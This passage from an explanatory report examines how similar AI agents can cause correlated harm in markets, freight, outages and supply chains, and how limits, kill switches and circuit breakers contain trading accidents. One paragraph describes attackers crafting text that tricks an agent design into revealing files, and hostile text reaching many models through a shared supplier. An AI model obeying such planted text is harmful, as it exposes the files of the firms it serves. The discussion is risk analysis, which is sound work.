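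All these results come from laboratories or simulations, and one of the tasks, naming a flower, has no consequences. Evidence from real markets is scarce, though Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cao and others that reports monoculture emerging among cryptocurrency traders with access to generative AI.

### Remedies and where they worked

Researchers have tested several ways to make agents less alike, and two of the studies concern investment. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI advisers that manage 5% of a stock market for their clients, using stock returns from 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. The advisers follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli sets the correlation of their opinions using Ross and colleagues' estimate. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026), by Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues at the investment technology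 firm Ai For Alpha, tests a trading rule on past prices.

| Remedy | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different models in place of copies | Quiz questions, small models (Begin and colleagues) | Error correlation 0.40 instead of 0.68 |
| Ten equal providers in place of one dominant one | Simulated market (Kohli) | No measurable change in market-wide selling |
| A different role for each copy, such as sceptic or specialist | Quiz questions, one small model (Begin and colleagues) | Error correlation down from 0.60 to 0.44, no loss of accuracy |
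| More randomness in some copies' answers | Quiz questions, one small model (Begin and colleagues) | Error correlation down to 0.45, accuracy 4.4 points lower |
| Random noise in each adviser's opinions | Simulated market (Kohli) | Up to 12% more market-wide selling, much higher trading costs |
| A penalty on the common trade | Past prices, one strategy (Benhamou and colleagues) | Largest loss 14.1% instead of 23.6%, but possibly by chance |
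| Different risk limits for different clients | Simulated market (Kohli) | 52% less market-wide selling |

Mixing models helps, up to a limit. By Begin and colleagues' figures, a very large group of copies of one model is equivalent to 1.5 independent forecasters. An even mix of two models raises that to 1.9, and an even mix of four raises it to 2.1. If the correlation between different models stays at 0.40, adding more models can't raise it above 2.5. This is compatible with Ross and colleagues' finding about companies, because they compared different models from one company with different models from several, whereas the gain here comes from replacing identical copies.

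In Kohli's market, mixing providers did not reduce the sales that push down all stocks at once. An adviser's opinions mostly move money from one stock to another, so shared opinions crowd clients into particular companies without taking much money out of the market. The market-wide selling came from automatic rules that cut every client's holdings when volatility rose or losses reached a limit. Varying those limits reduced this selling because clients no longer sold on the same day. Danielsson and Shin described the same problem among banks that had identical VaR limits and used no AI.

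In Kohli's simulation, provider diversity did reduce the damage when one provider's model went wrong. A false, pessimistic reading of the news caused the market to fall 1.05% when it affected a provider with 80% of the advisers, but only 0.19% when the provider had 10%. When the false reading affected every provider, the market fell about 1.2–1.3%, whether one provider dominated or ten had equal shares. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model before trouble starts. In the simulation, that would contain the damage from a faulty model, but it would not help if false news affected every model.

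These results depend on Kohli's assumption that opinions cause only modest shifts between investments. Real advisers built on language models might all respond to alarming news by telling clients to sell everything, in which case the models' similarity would matter much more.

Varying the instructions is cheaper than renting a second model, and giving each copy a different role worked surprisingly well on quiz questions. Ballestero and colleagues also found that models differed more when told to list many valid answers and then pick one at random. That works for tasks like naming a city, where any valid answer will do, but a firm can't ask an agent that approves payments to choose at random among plausible decisions. In Kohli's market, random opinions mainly generated pointless trades.

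Another possibility is to train models on different data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study this mathematically in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. If a model has a 10% chance of error on some case, three models trained on separate samples are all wrong 0.1% of the time. When only one sample is available, retraining on it can still help if the errors come from random choices made during training, but not if the sample lacks the relevant cases. If a sample is just large enough to contain one example of a rare group on average, there is a 37% chance that it contains none, and every model trained on it may then fail on that group. Cutting the 37% to 0.1% takes about seven times as much data.

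A penalty on common trades tackles the incentive to crowd. In Benhamou and colleagues' model, N funds follow the same signal, and each counts the price impact on its own position but ignores the cost to the others. Let a be the strength of the signal, h the cost of bearing risk and L the price impact. Then

position each fund chooses = a / (h + L(N + 1))

position that is best for the group = a / (h + 2LN)

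With ten funds, a and h equal to 1 and L equal to 0.1, each fund holds 0.476 when 0.333 would be best, or 43% too much. A charge that grows with the other funds' positions would correct this exactly, but whoever set it would need to know those positions. The tested trading rule uses prices instead, marking down investments whose prices have recently moved most closely with the rest.

The rule reduced the largest loss of a momentum strategy in ten exchange-traded funds between 2012 and July 2026, with almost no change in return per unit of risk. The statistical uncertainty is wide enough to include no improvement. The test is also weak evidence about crowding by AI, since investments can move together for many other reasons. It covers only one investor, and if every fund adopted the same rule, they might all crowd into the investments it favoured next.

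### Testing whole populations

Ross and colleagues propose testing how alike groups of models are, in addition to testing each model separately. Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction markets track the effective number of independent traders. Kohli shows that a regulator could estimate this without seeing any client's trades. Scale each agent's net daily trade so that it has an average of zero and a variance of 1, and let S be the total for all N agents. Then

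average of S² = N + N(N − 1)ρ

effective number of independent agents = N² / (average of S²)

If 100 agents act independently, S² averages 100 and the effective number is 100. If S² averages 5,050, the correlation is 0.5 and the effective number is about 2. Each platform only needs to report a sum, and it can add a little random noise to protect its clients.

But correlation alone was a poor warning sign. Kohli simulated 240 markets with different characteristics and used data from the first half of each to try to predict forced selling in the second. The concentration of providers had no predictive value, and the correlation of the advisers' opinions explained 12% of the variation. An index that combined the size of the advisers' total trades with volatility and price impact explained 56%. This supports measures like days to sell, which compare the size of a position with what the market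 can absorb, because even a hundred identical agents can't do much damage if they have very little money.

Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in April 2026 that the Bank was developing simulations with international counterparts to test when a population of AI trading agents might herd and make a crisis worse. Her letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, replied to Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had recommended stress tests specific to AI. The work could also examine whether agents would behave better if their objectives took account of public policy. The partners are the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, according to a Hong Kong newspaper report, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). Business Quarter describes one part of the work, Project Logos, in which AI agents act as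 portfolio managers in simulated markets.

None of these accounts gives any results. To add much to what Ross and colleagues found, the simulations would need several models in the same market, different instructions for different agents, and borrowed money, which led to the forced sales that did so much of the damage in 1998 and 2007. They should also let agents stop trading, since Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee has warned that AI agents could threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Even a very good simulated market would leave out most of the agents that firms use today, because they do not trade.

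## When similar behaviour does harm outside financial markets

Agents that answer customers or repair software can all make the same mistake without moving any price. In 1998 and 2007, funds affected one another through prices, and their borrowing forced them to react when prices moved. Outside trading, agents can affect one another by competing for the same capacity, relying on the same supplier, reading the same false text or acting on one another's output. The evidence for these channels ranges from well-documented outages to untested scenarios.

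### Harm that adds up and harm that feeds on itself

Suppose 1,000 firms use agents to answer tax questions, and each agent has a 1% chance of misreading a new rule. If the errors are independent, about ten firms get each rule wrong. If all the firms rent the same model and err together, all 1,000 get about one rule in 100 wrong and the rest right. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, and no firm's error causes another's, so the harm is additive.

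Harms that simply add up can still be worse when they happen all at once. A borrower wrongly rejected by one lender can try another, unless the second lender's model makes the same error. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that common weaknesses in widely used models could leave some households or businesses without a service.

If each unit of harm causes g further units, as in the forced-selling loop of August 2007, each original unit grows to a total of 1/(1 − g) units, provided g is between −1 and 1. Harm from the tax agents causes no further harm, so g is zero and the total is 1. If people react to harm in a way that relieves it, g is negative, and at −0.5 the total is 0.67.

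Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, derive a version of g for a market in which some investors trade on AI predictions:

g = (share of AI-driven investors × correlation of their signals × feedback) / price impact

Feedback means how strongly predictions change the values they predict. If feedback is zero, g is also zero, however similar the investors are. Their similarity then makes prices more volatile but doesn't set off a spiral. Meng and Chen estimate that the multiplier in real markets is between 1.18 and 1.54. Their estimate relies on a guess that about 70% of investors are AI-driven, which they infer from how similar institutions' holdings have become. Holdings can converge for other reasons, so the formula is more useful than the estimate.

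### Fifty shippers and one favourite carrier

Road freight has a price and a queue. In the simulation by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, fifty shippers' agents, built on small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hired trucks from twenty carriers for thirty days. Each day every agent had one load and ranked three carriers. If the first was full, the load went to the second and then the third, and if all three were full it stayed behind. Within fixed limits, each carrier then adjusted its price:

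tomorrow's price = today's price × [1 + 0.10 × (tons requested / capacity − 1)]

A carrier with requests for three times its capacity would raise its price by 20%.

On the first day, in the main version with OpenAI's model, between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents, depending on the run, made the most popular carrier their first choice. Given the same carriers, models from all three companies favoured the same one. The top three carriers together received an average of 79% of first choices.

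The crowd then partly dispersed, and by the end of the month the top three carriers' share had settled at 42%, compared with 18% when agents chose at random. In one run, the most popular carrier's share fell from 74% to about 12% as its price rose to the maximum. Slower price changes delayed the dispersal but led to much the same result, because carriers with full trucks were turning shippers away anyway.

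The agents in the freight market were alike and shared a price, but g was negative because crowding made the popular carrier more expensive and harder to book, which gave agents a reason to leave. In August 2007, by contrast, losses gave funds a reason to join the selling. The correction in the freight market still raised the average price paid from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units and halved the shippers' net benefit.

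When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the language models with one fixed scoring formula, every shipper ranked the same three carriers, and only 23% of loads found a truck, down from about 90%.

Showing agents each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by about a third and doubled the shippers' net benefit, because the agents did not crowd onto the same carrier on the first day. Mixing the three companies' models had no clear effect, as expected when they all prefer the same carrier, but five runs may be too few to detect a modest effect.

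All fifty agents also had the same prompt apart from a stated priority, such as cost or reliability. Real firms would write their own instructions, so Ezaki and colleagues treat the first-day crowding as a worst case. Their carriers also followed a mechanical pricing rule, whereas a real carrier might learn how to get the models to choose it.

AI agents that manage electricity use could keep crowding into the same hours if prices respond too late to spread them out. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes herding by energy-trading agents in a scenario about a future power grid. Suppose 100,000 electric cars each draw 7 kilowatts, and their agents all charge them in whichever hour was cheapest the day before. They add 700 megawatts of demand to that hour and make it expensive, so the next day they all move to another hour and never spread out. Both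 this example and the study's scenario are hypothetical.

### Three AI services down in one morning

Shared suppliers have already caused failures. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) described it as unusual for all three to fail at once.

According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Grok's owner, SpaceXAI, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologized to "impacted compute partners". Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue for Claude's errors. ITPro reports that Anthropic rents all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, although it also uses several other suppliers. A firm that used Claude and kept Grok as a backup may therefore have been relying on the same data centre for both.

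Nobody has confirmed this. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* notes that no vendor has linked the incidents. OpenAI attributed 34 minutes of trouble to its own routing error, and outages at three companies can overlap by coincidence.

Some users suggested that people who couldn't reach Grok or Claude had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's explanation doesn't support that for the first set of errors, but the mechanism is possible. If three equal providers each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, splitting its customers evenly between the other two would push each to 105%. At 60%, they would have coped. A backup plan is sensible for each firm, but if every firm has the same one, one outage can cause the next in a feedback loop that doesn't depend on borrowing or prices.

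An outage is easier to notice than a drop in quality. During an outage in March 2026, a network fault produced errors that customers could see, and Anthropic moved the work to healthy machines (*Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6*, 2026). Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. An agent that depended on Claude would have kept working during those weeks, but less well, and its owner could easily have blamed the prompt or the task.

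### The same false text

One false statement can mislead every agent that reads it. The nearest documented case comes from the stock market, where a typographical error made shares in the ride-hailing company Lyft jump 67% almost instantly in after-hours trading. Meng and Chen cite it as an example of algorithms responding alike. A jump that large at least draws attention to the error.

Outside markets, the harm from an accidental error usually grows in proportion to the number of agents that make it. If five hundred agents read the wrong refund policy, five hundred sets of customers get the wrong refund. Deliberate attacks are different because similarity can make them profitable. Suppose it costs $10,000 to find a text that tricks one design of agent into revealing files, and each firm's files are worth $100 to the attacker. If 1,000 firms are split evenly among twenty designs, cracking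 one design exposes fifty firms and brings in $5,000, so the attack loses money. If all 1,000 firms use the same design, cracking it brings in $100,000.

Using different models may not be enough to prevent this. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium thought that dependencies could create shared attack surfaces even where the models differ, according to the Bank's minutes of their February 2026 meeting. For instance, two unrelated models that read the same supplier's database can receive the same hostile text.

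A false claim will keep spreading if each agent that believes it publishes something that convinces more than one other agent. An agent that checks several pages will then find that they agree, and the pages will look like independent sources.

### Agents downstream of other agents

Supply chains show how a small change can grow as each participant reacts to the last. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a factory each keep two weeks' stock, so each orders

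latest weekly demand + 2 × (change in demand since last week)

If customers' purchases rise from 100 to 110 and stay there, the orders are:

| | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Factory orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First week | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| Second week | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |

Each link in the supply chain triples the change, so an increase of 10 becomes 270 at the factory. Economists call this the bullwhip effect, and it long predates AI. Similar behaviour makes it worse when every link overreacts. If the wholesaler passed on the shop's orders unchanged, the factory's increase would be 90.

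Ezaki and colleagues describe a 2026 simulation by Long and others in which language-model agents ran every stage of a supply chain. The agents' decisions varied widely between runs of the simulation, a related problem that Long and others call "agent bullwhip". Asking the model the same question several times did not fix the problem.

Software maintenance may offer a real case. In November 2026 a series of outages hit large organizations. A failure of Microsoft's Exchange Online left 450 million users without email for nearly a day, and a network failure at the US Federal Aviation Administration led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that US authorities blamed the much larger volume of security patches at companies. AI models had found thousands of vulnerabilities in the preceding months, and administrators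 had less time to prepare each fix. If hurried fixes contain new bugs and models find those too, administrators will have even more fixes to prepare.

The outages happened, but the evidence linking them to AI is weaker. Microsoft blamed two bugs, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months, and the aviation agency's outage started with a router. Neither reported explanation includes a rushed patch.

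### Is finance the wrong comparison?

There is a good case that the harm from similar behaviour is specific to financial markets. Most agents do unrelated work. A coding agent at an insurer and a booking agent at a hotel don't compete for anything scarce, except perhaps their vendor's computing capacity. They have no leverage and face no margin calls, so nobody can force them to act at the worst moment. Darius and colleagues take the dangers of interacting agents seriously, but they write that a financial collapse has an interaction structure that probably occurs in no other domain.

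*Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, a discussion paper built on a game-theoretic model, finds that AI makes crises faster and more severe by amplifying leverage, liquidity stress and opacity. Of these, only opacity might apply to an agent that drafts letters, because the agent has no debts and no assets to sell.

At the February meeting of the Bank of England's consortium, some members asked whether, even in markets, AI-driven scenarios posed any new risk compared with algorithmic trading in general. Others replied that AI adds scale and non-determinism, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Scale is a fair answer. Non-determinism makes agents harder to test, but it may also reduce the risk by making copies less alike, since the perfectly consistent formula did worst in the freight simulation.

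The reply to the sceptics is that mistakes outside markets can be harder to undo and harder to notice. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades and most prices recovered the same afternoon, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a medical record. In August 2007 the funds also knew each evening how much they had lost, even if they did not know why. When agents at many firms make the same clerical error, there is no drop in price to alert the firms.

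Suppose each of 1,000 firms gives its agent 200 tasks a day, and a shared fault spoils one in 200. Each firm sees about one bad result a day, which looks like bad luck. Together, the firms get 1,000 bad results a day, or 90,000 if the fault lasts for three months. According to the Bank of England's minutes of the consortium's June 2026 meeting, members distinguished contagion that follows a provider's outage within minutes from slow contagion like this, which may become apparent only when someone compares firms.

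Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a comparison is hard to make because no single company sees the whole system. A model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the customers may not know those weaknesses. This is a legal analysis and doesn't measure how often shared faults go unnoticed.

Irreversible and hidden errors make additive harm larger, but they don't create a spiral. The sceptics are mostly right about this for the agents that firms use today. The exceptions are agents that compete for limited capacity, agents that act on one another's output, and agents whose counterparties are fragile, because an agent without debts can still damage an organization that has them.

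In June, consortium members raised the possibility that AI tools could influence customers' behaviour at scale, and that agents might actively drive it. Suppose a million savers at one bank each let an agent move £5,000 to whichever bank looks safest, and the agents all read the same false report that their savers' bank is in trouble. The bank loses £5 billion of deposits. The withdrawals make it less safe, so even an agent that ignored the report now has a good reason to move its saver's money. The run on LTCM in September 1998 had the same structure, with nervous counterparties in place of the agents.

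## Limits, kill switches and circuit breakers in markets

Many trading accidents happen too quickly to diagnose in time, so brokers and exchanges have controls that block orders or halt trading before anyone knows the cause. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital had no working control of this kind and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. That morning its software made trades that no customer had ordered, while its staff tried to find out why. The best account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

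### A missed server and a missing counter

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the exchanges until they added up to the original. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if switched on.

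In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers. On the eighth, the setting still started Power Peg.

| When | What happened | Control that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
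| 2005 | Knight moves the counter and disables it for Power Peg | Retesting the old code, or deleting it |
| From 27 July 2012 | The technician misses one server | A second person to check the installation |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | Staff receive 97 automatic e-mails that mention "Power Peg disabled" | Treating these messages as alarms |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server sends child orders without end | An automatic comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
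| Soon after | Unwanted shares pile up in an account with a $2 million limit | A link from the limit to the router, so that a breach blocks new orders |
| During the 45 minutes | Staff look for the fault while the router keeps trading | Clear instructions on when to disconnect a system |
| During the 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven good servers, which then start Power Peg too | A way to stop the router without first finding the fault |

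The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted long positions and $3.15 billion of unwanted short positions. These grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that pace the account would have passed its $2 million limit in the first second. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

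The first two controls in the table would have prevented the accident, but each works only against a specific mistake that somebody anticipated. A limit on what leaves the router works against any fault that produces too many orders. Knight had reason to add such a limit before the accident. In October 2011, one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, and the SEC criticized it for responding so narrowly.

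Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

### Checks before an order leaves

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. The market access rule applies to brokers that connect directly to exchanges. It requires pre-trade limits, which automatically block orders before they reach the market if they would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital threshold. Where appropriate, brokers must also set narrower limits by sector or by security (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). They must also block orders whose price or size looks wrong or that appear to be duplicates. The chief executive has to certify the controls every year.

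Knight had some of these controls, but not in the router. The firm agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

A position limit has to count orders that are still waiting as well as completed trades:

current position + orders already sent + new order ≤ limit

Suppose the limit is $2 million, the firm holds $1.2 million and it has $700,000 of orders waiting. A new order for $200,000 would bring the total to $2.1 million, so the check blocks it. If the check counted only the $1.2 million, as Knight's position limits did with the positions it held, it would let the order through, along with everything else the router could send before the exchanges reported the first trades.

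Brokers also weaken their limits through everyday use. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of findings from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes firms that set unreasonable thresholds and firms that relied on a vendor's controls without understanding them. It also tells firms to make sure they reverse temporary changes to thresholds. Staff have a reason to raise a limit when it blocks good business, and forgetting to lower it again causes no immediate loss.

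Pre-trade limits do little against orders that a firm intends to send. The seller in May 2010 wanted to sell all 75,000 contracts. In August 2007, some funds were cutting their positions, which a limit on position size would have encouraged.

### Cancelling everything at once

A kill switch stops all the activity of one system or one firm. In the European Union, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets the rules for firms that trade by algorithm. It covers how firms deploy new algorithms and manage software changes, both weak points at Knight. Its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* also requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues.

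ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a kill switch need not be a literal button. A firm may run several separate systems, but it must be able to withdraw all its orders, or any chosen subset, with a single decision. Being able to withdraw only some orders is valuable. Knight's router accounted for about 1% of trading in US-listed shares and the whole firm for about 10%, so disconnecting only the router would have disturbed the market much less than disconnecting the firm.

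A firm has to know where its orders come from to switch off the right part of its trading system. The EU rules therefore require firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order. Knight's staff couldn't do this quickly, because the account with the growing position held leftover positions from several sources.

A kill switch doesn't undo trades. If Knight had disconnected the router after five minutes, it would still have held about $740 million of unwanted positions, assuming they built up at the average pace, and might have lost about $50 million. Cancelling orders can also create a new risk. A firm that has bought $10 million of shares and is about to sell $10 million of futures as a hedge will be fully exposed to the market if the switch cancels the futures order.

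Exchanges need their own kill switch in case a member's systems stop responding. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders when the member can't delete them itself and asks for help. Venues can also use the switch to cancel erroneous duplicate orders, or after a suspension.

### A price band on one share

Limits and kill switches act on one firm. A circuit breaker pauses trading in a security, or a whole market, for everyone when the price crosses a set threshold. After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced price bands for single shares:

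band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the percentage is 5% for shares of large companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for shares priced at $3 or less. The exchanges update the reference price only when it would change by at least 1%.

If a large company's share has a reference price of $40, its band runs from $38 to $42, and no exchange may trade it outside that band. If sellers push the lowest offer down to $38, a 15-second "limit state" begins. Trading continues as usual if buyers take those offers or the sellers withdraw them before the 15 seconds end. Otherwise, trading in the share pauses for five minutes on every exchange.

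Suppose buyers do take the offers, and the average price over five minutes falls to $38.80. The new band runs from $36.86 to $40.74, so the share can keep falling. The band limits how fast the price can fall, but not how far. A share that lost 4% steadily every five minutes would never reach the bottom of the band, but would be down nearly 39% after an hour.

The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Plan Operating Committee, the group of exchanges and FINRA that runs the bands, records 97,195 limit states in shares that year. Only 10,763 of these, or one in nine, led to a pause. In the other cases, somebody traded or changed an order within 15 seconds. We can't tell from these counts whether prices would have been worse without the bands.

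The exchanges have designed different bands for overnight trading, when there are fewer buyers and sellers. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves 20% bands that the exchanges expect to start using on 6 December 2026. These bands stay fixed all night, and reaching one doesn't cause an automatic pause. The exchange that lists the share may halt trading in it, but trading then can't resume until the overnight session ends, because there are likely to be more buyers by then.

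### Halting the whole market

If the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, all US exchanges stop trading shares and share options for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The first two halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

The exchanges took several attempts to arrive at these numbers, according to their own review, the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). After the crash of October 1987, they agreed to halt trading if the Dow fell by 250 points, which was then 12%. By early 1997 the index had risen so much that a 250-point fall was less than 4%, so they raised the trigger to 350 points. In October 1997 the Dow fell by that amount, which was only 4.5%, and trading halted for half an hour. When it resumed, the Dow fell about another 200 points and the market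 closed early for the day.

The exchanges decided that they had halted the market for too small a fall, so they switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10%. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% without reaching that threshold, and they lowered it to 7%. Fixing a threshold beforehand avoids a debate during a crisis about when to halt trading. But the threshold can go out of date like any other model parameter, and the exchanges have tended to correct it only after an event showed it was wrong.

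South Korea may be facing this problem now. Its first circuit breaker halts trading for 20 minutes after the KOSPI index falls 8% (Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026)). This happened on 28 July 2026, a day when all three of Goldman's hedge-fund groups lost money, and the market halted again the next day (The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026)). By 6 November, when the index fell more than 8% within three minutes of opening, the exchange had used its circuit breakers ten times that year (The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026)). Either 2026 had unusually many emergencies, or an 8% fall was no longer a good sign of one.

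### Did the halts of March 2020 help?

US markets reached the 7% trigger four times in eight trading days at the start of the pandemic.

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500 at its lowest that day | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

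The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Prices moved much less from second to second after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes after each halt ended. A study by the WFE, the exchanges' trade association, also found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts.

I find this encouraging but not very strong.

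Exchange representatives and trading firms wrote the first study, and the exchanges' association wrote the second. Turbulence also tends to die down after a sudden burst, with or without a halt, and nobody can observe how those mornings would have gone without one. The index fell further after all four halts, but that doesn't in itself mean they failed. A halt should give people time to think and collect orders, and bad news about a pandemic was a good reason for prices to fall.

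### Racing to sell before the halt

China's experience was much worse. Its market-wide circuit breaker took effect at the start of January 2016. A fall of 5% paused trading, and 7% ended it for the day. According to MIT Sloan, the market reached the triggers on 4 and 7 January, two of the breaker's first four trading days, and the authorities then abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed price adjustment.

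The usual explanation is the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so make the halt more likely. This can be perfectly rational. Suppose an investor needs to sell today, and let

- c be the extra cost of selling everything immediately instead of gradually,
- p be the chance that a halt arrives first,
- D be the expected loss from being unable to sell during the halt.

The investor should sell immediately if p × D is greater than c. Suppose c is 0.5%. If a halt would last until the next day, D might be 5%, so any chance of a halt above 10% justifies selling immediately. As each investor sells, the price moves closer to the trigger, which raises p for everyone else. For a 15-minute halt, D might be only 0.4%, so selling immediately isn't worth it even if the halt is certain.

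China's triggers were therefore a bad combination, because once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would leave investors unable to trade until the next day. The US triggers in October 1997 had been almost as close together, and the second had also closed the market for the day. US officials and exchanges later suspected that this arrangement had added to the selling.

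*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with a circuit breaker. In the model, volatility and trading rise sharply as the price approaches the trigger, and a halt becomes more likely. The paper's data support these predictions. It concludes that a halt harms investors who trade to share risk but can help when much of the trading is irrational speculation. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a rush to sell shares to a bank run. Circuit breakers are supposed to contain such rushes, but the paper describes them as poorly understood.

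Both exchange studies of March 2020 found evidence against a magnet effect. The WFE study found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The Working Group noted that the index kept falling after the 7% halts but stopped short of 13%, so the triggers did not seem to be attracting it. But a magnet effect would appear before a halt, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had already fallen to their overnight limits, which left little time for a rush to sell. Since price bands were introduced, the index had fallen at least 6% on five days, and on four of them the fall reached 7%. A magnet effect could explain this, but so could heavy selling alone.

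The American and Chinese results are compatible if the length of the halt matters as much as the simple calculation suggests. The 20% trigger would then be the most dangerous one in the US, because it closes the market for the day. The Working Group lacked the data to draw a conclusion about it.

Regulators could also change what triggers a halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical study, proposes halting trading when volatility reaches a set level, regardless of how far the price has fallen. This weakens the magnet effect in the study's model, but it would also make halts harder for firms to plan for.

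### A phone call, an auction and a rehearsal

A halt on one exchange is of limited use if sellers can go to another. In March 2020, the stock exchanges' systems automatically halted trading in more than 9,000 stocks, but CME halted stock-index futures manually after hearing the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during the delays. The delays did little harm, but in May 2010 most of the steep fall in the futures took only a few minutes.

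Because circuit breakers act automatically, a wrong number can halt all trading. The US market-wide breakers depend on one company's calculation of the S&P 500, so the Working Group recommended a second, independent calculation.

Exchanges also need rules for restarting trading. After a halt, they collect orders and hold an auction at the single price that lets the most orders trade. Since October 2020, US stock-index futures have reopened five minutes before shares, so that traders have a recent price to go by. Some exchanges also extend the auction if its price would be too far from the last one. In March 2020, exchange-traded funds with this protection were less likely to be paused again soon after reopening.

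Rehearsals reveal problems that nobody notices in written plans. In 2019, while preparing their first test of how to open on the morning after a 20% fall, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for it and that one of the shared data systems would have rejected the main exchanges' closing prices on the day of the fall. They fixed both in March 2020. The Working Group later recommended that important trading firms take part in at least one test a year, because an exchange can't restart a market if its members' computers misread the message to resume.

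### When every firm stops

In May 2010 the automatic pauses at trading firms took many buyers out of the market together. Suppose twenty similar firms stand ready to buy, and a large sale pushes the price down by 2% when all of them are active. If the fall is inversely proportional to the number of firms still buying, the same sale has these effects:

| Firms still buying | Fall caused by the sale |
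|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% |
| 19 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 20.0% |

If all twenty firms stop at a fall of 2%, no buyers remain. A firm that tests only its own stop will see the result in the second row and reasonably conclude that the stop is harmless. ESMA's explanation of the kill switch describes "adequate and gradual procedures" to limit the risk of disorderly markets.

An exchange's halt is safer because it stops sellers as well as buyers. But US market-wide halts are triggered only by a fall in one share index, the S&P 500. Much of LTCM's loss in August 1998 came from bonds and swaps, and the S&P 500 rose on two of the worst days for quantitative funds in August 2007. Firms have only their own stops to limit losses like these.

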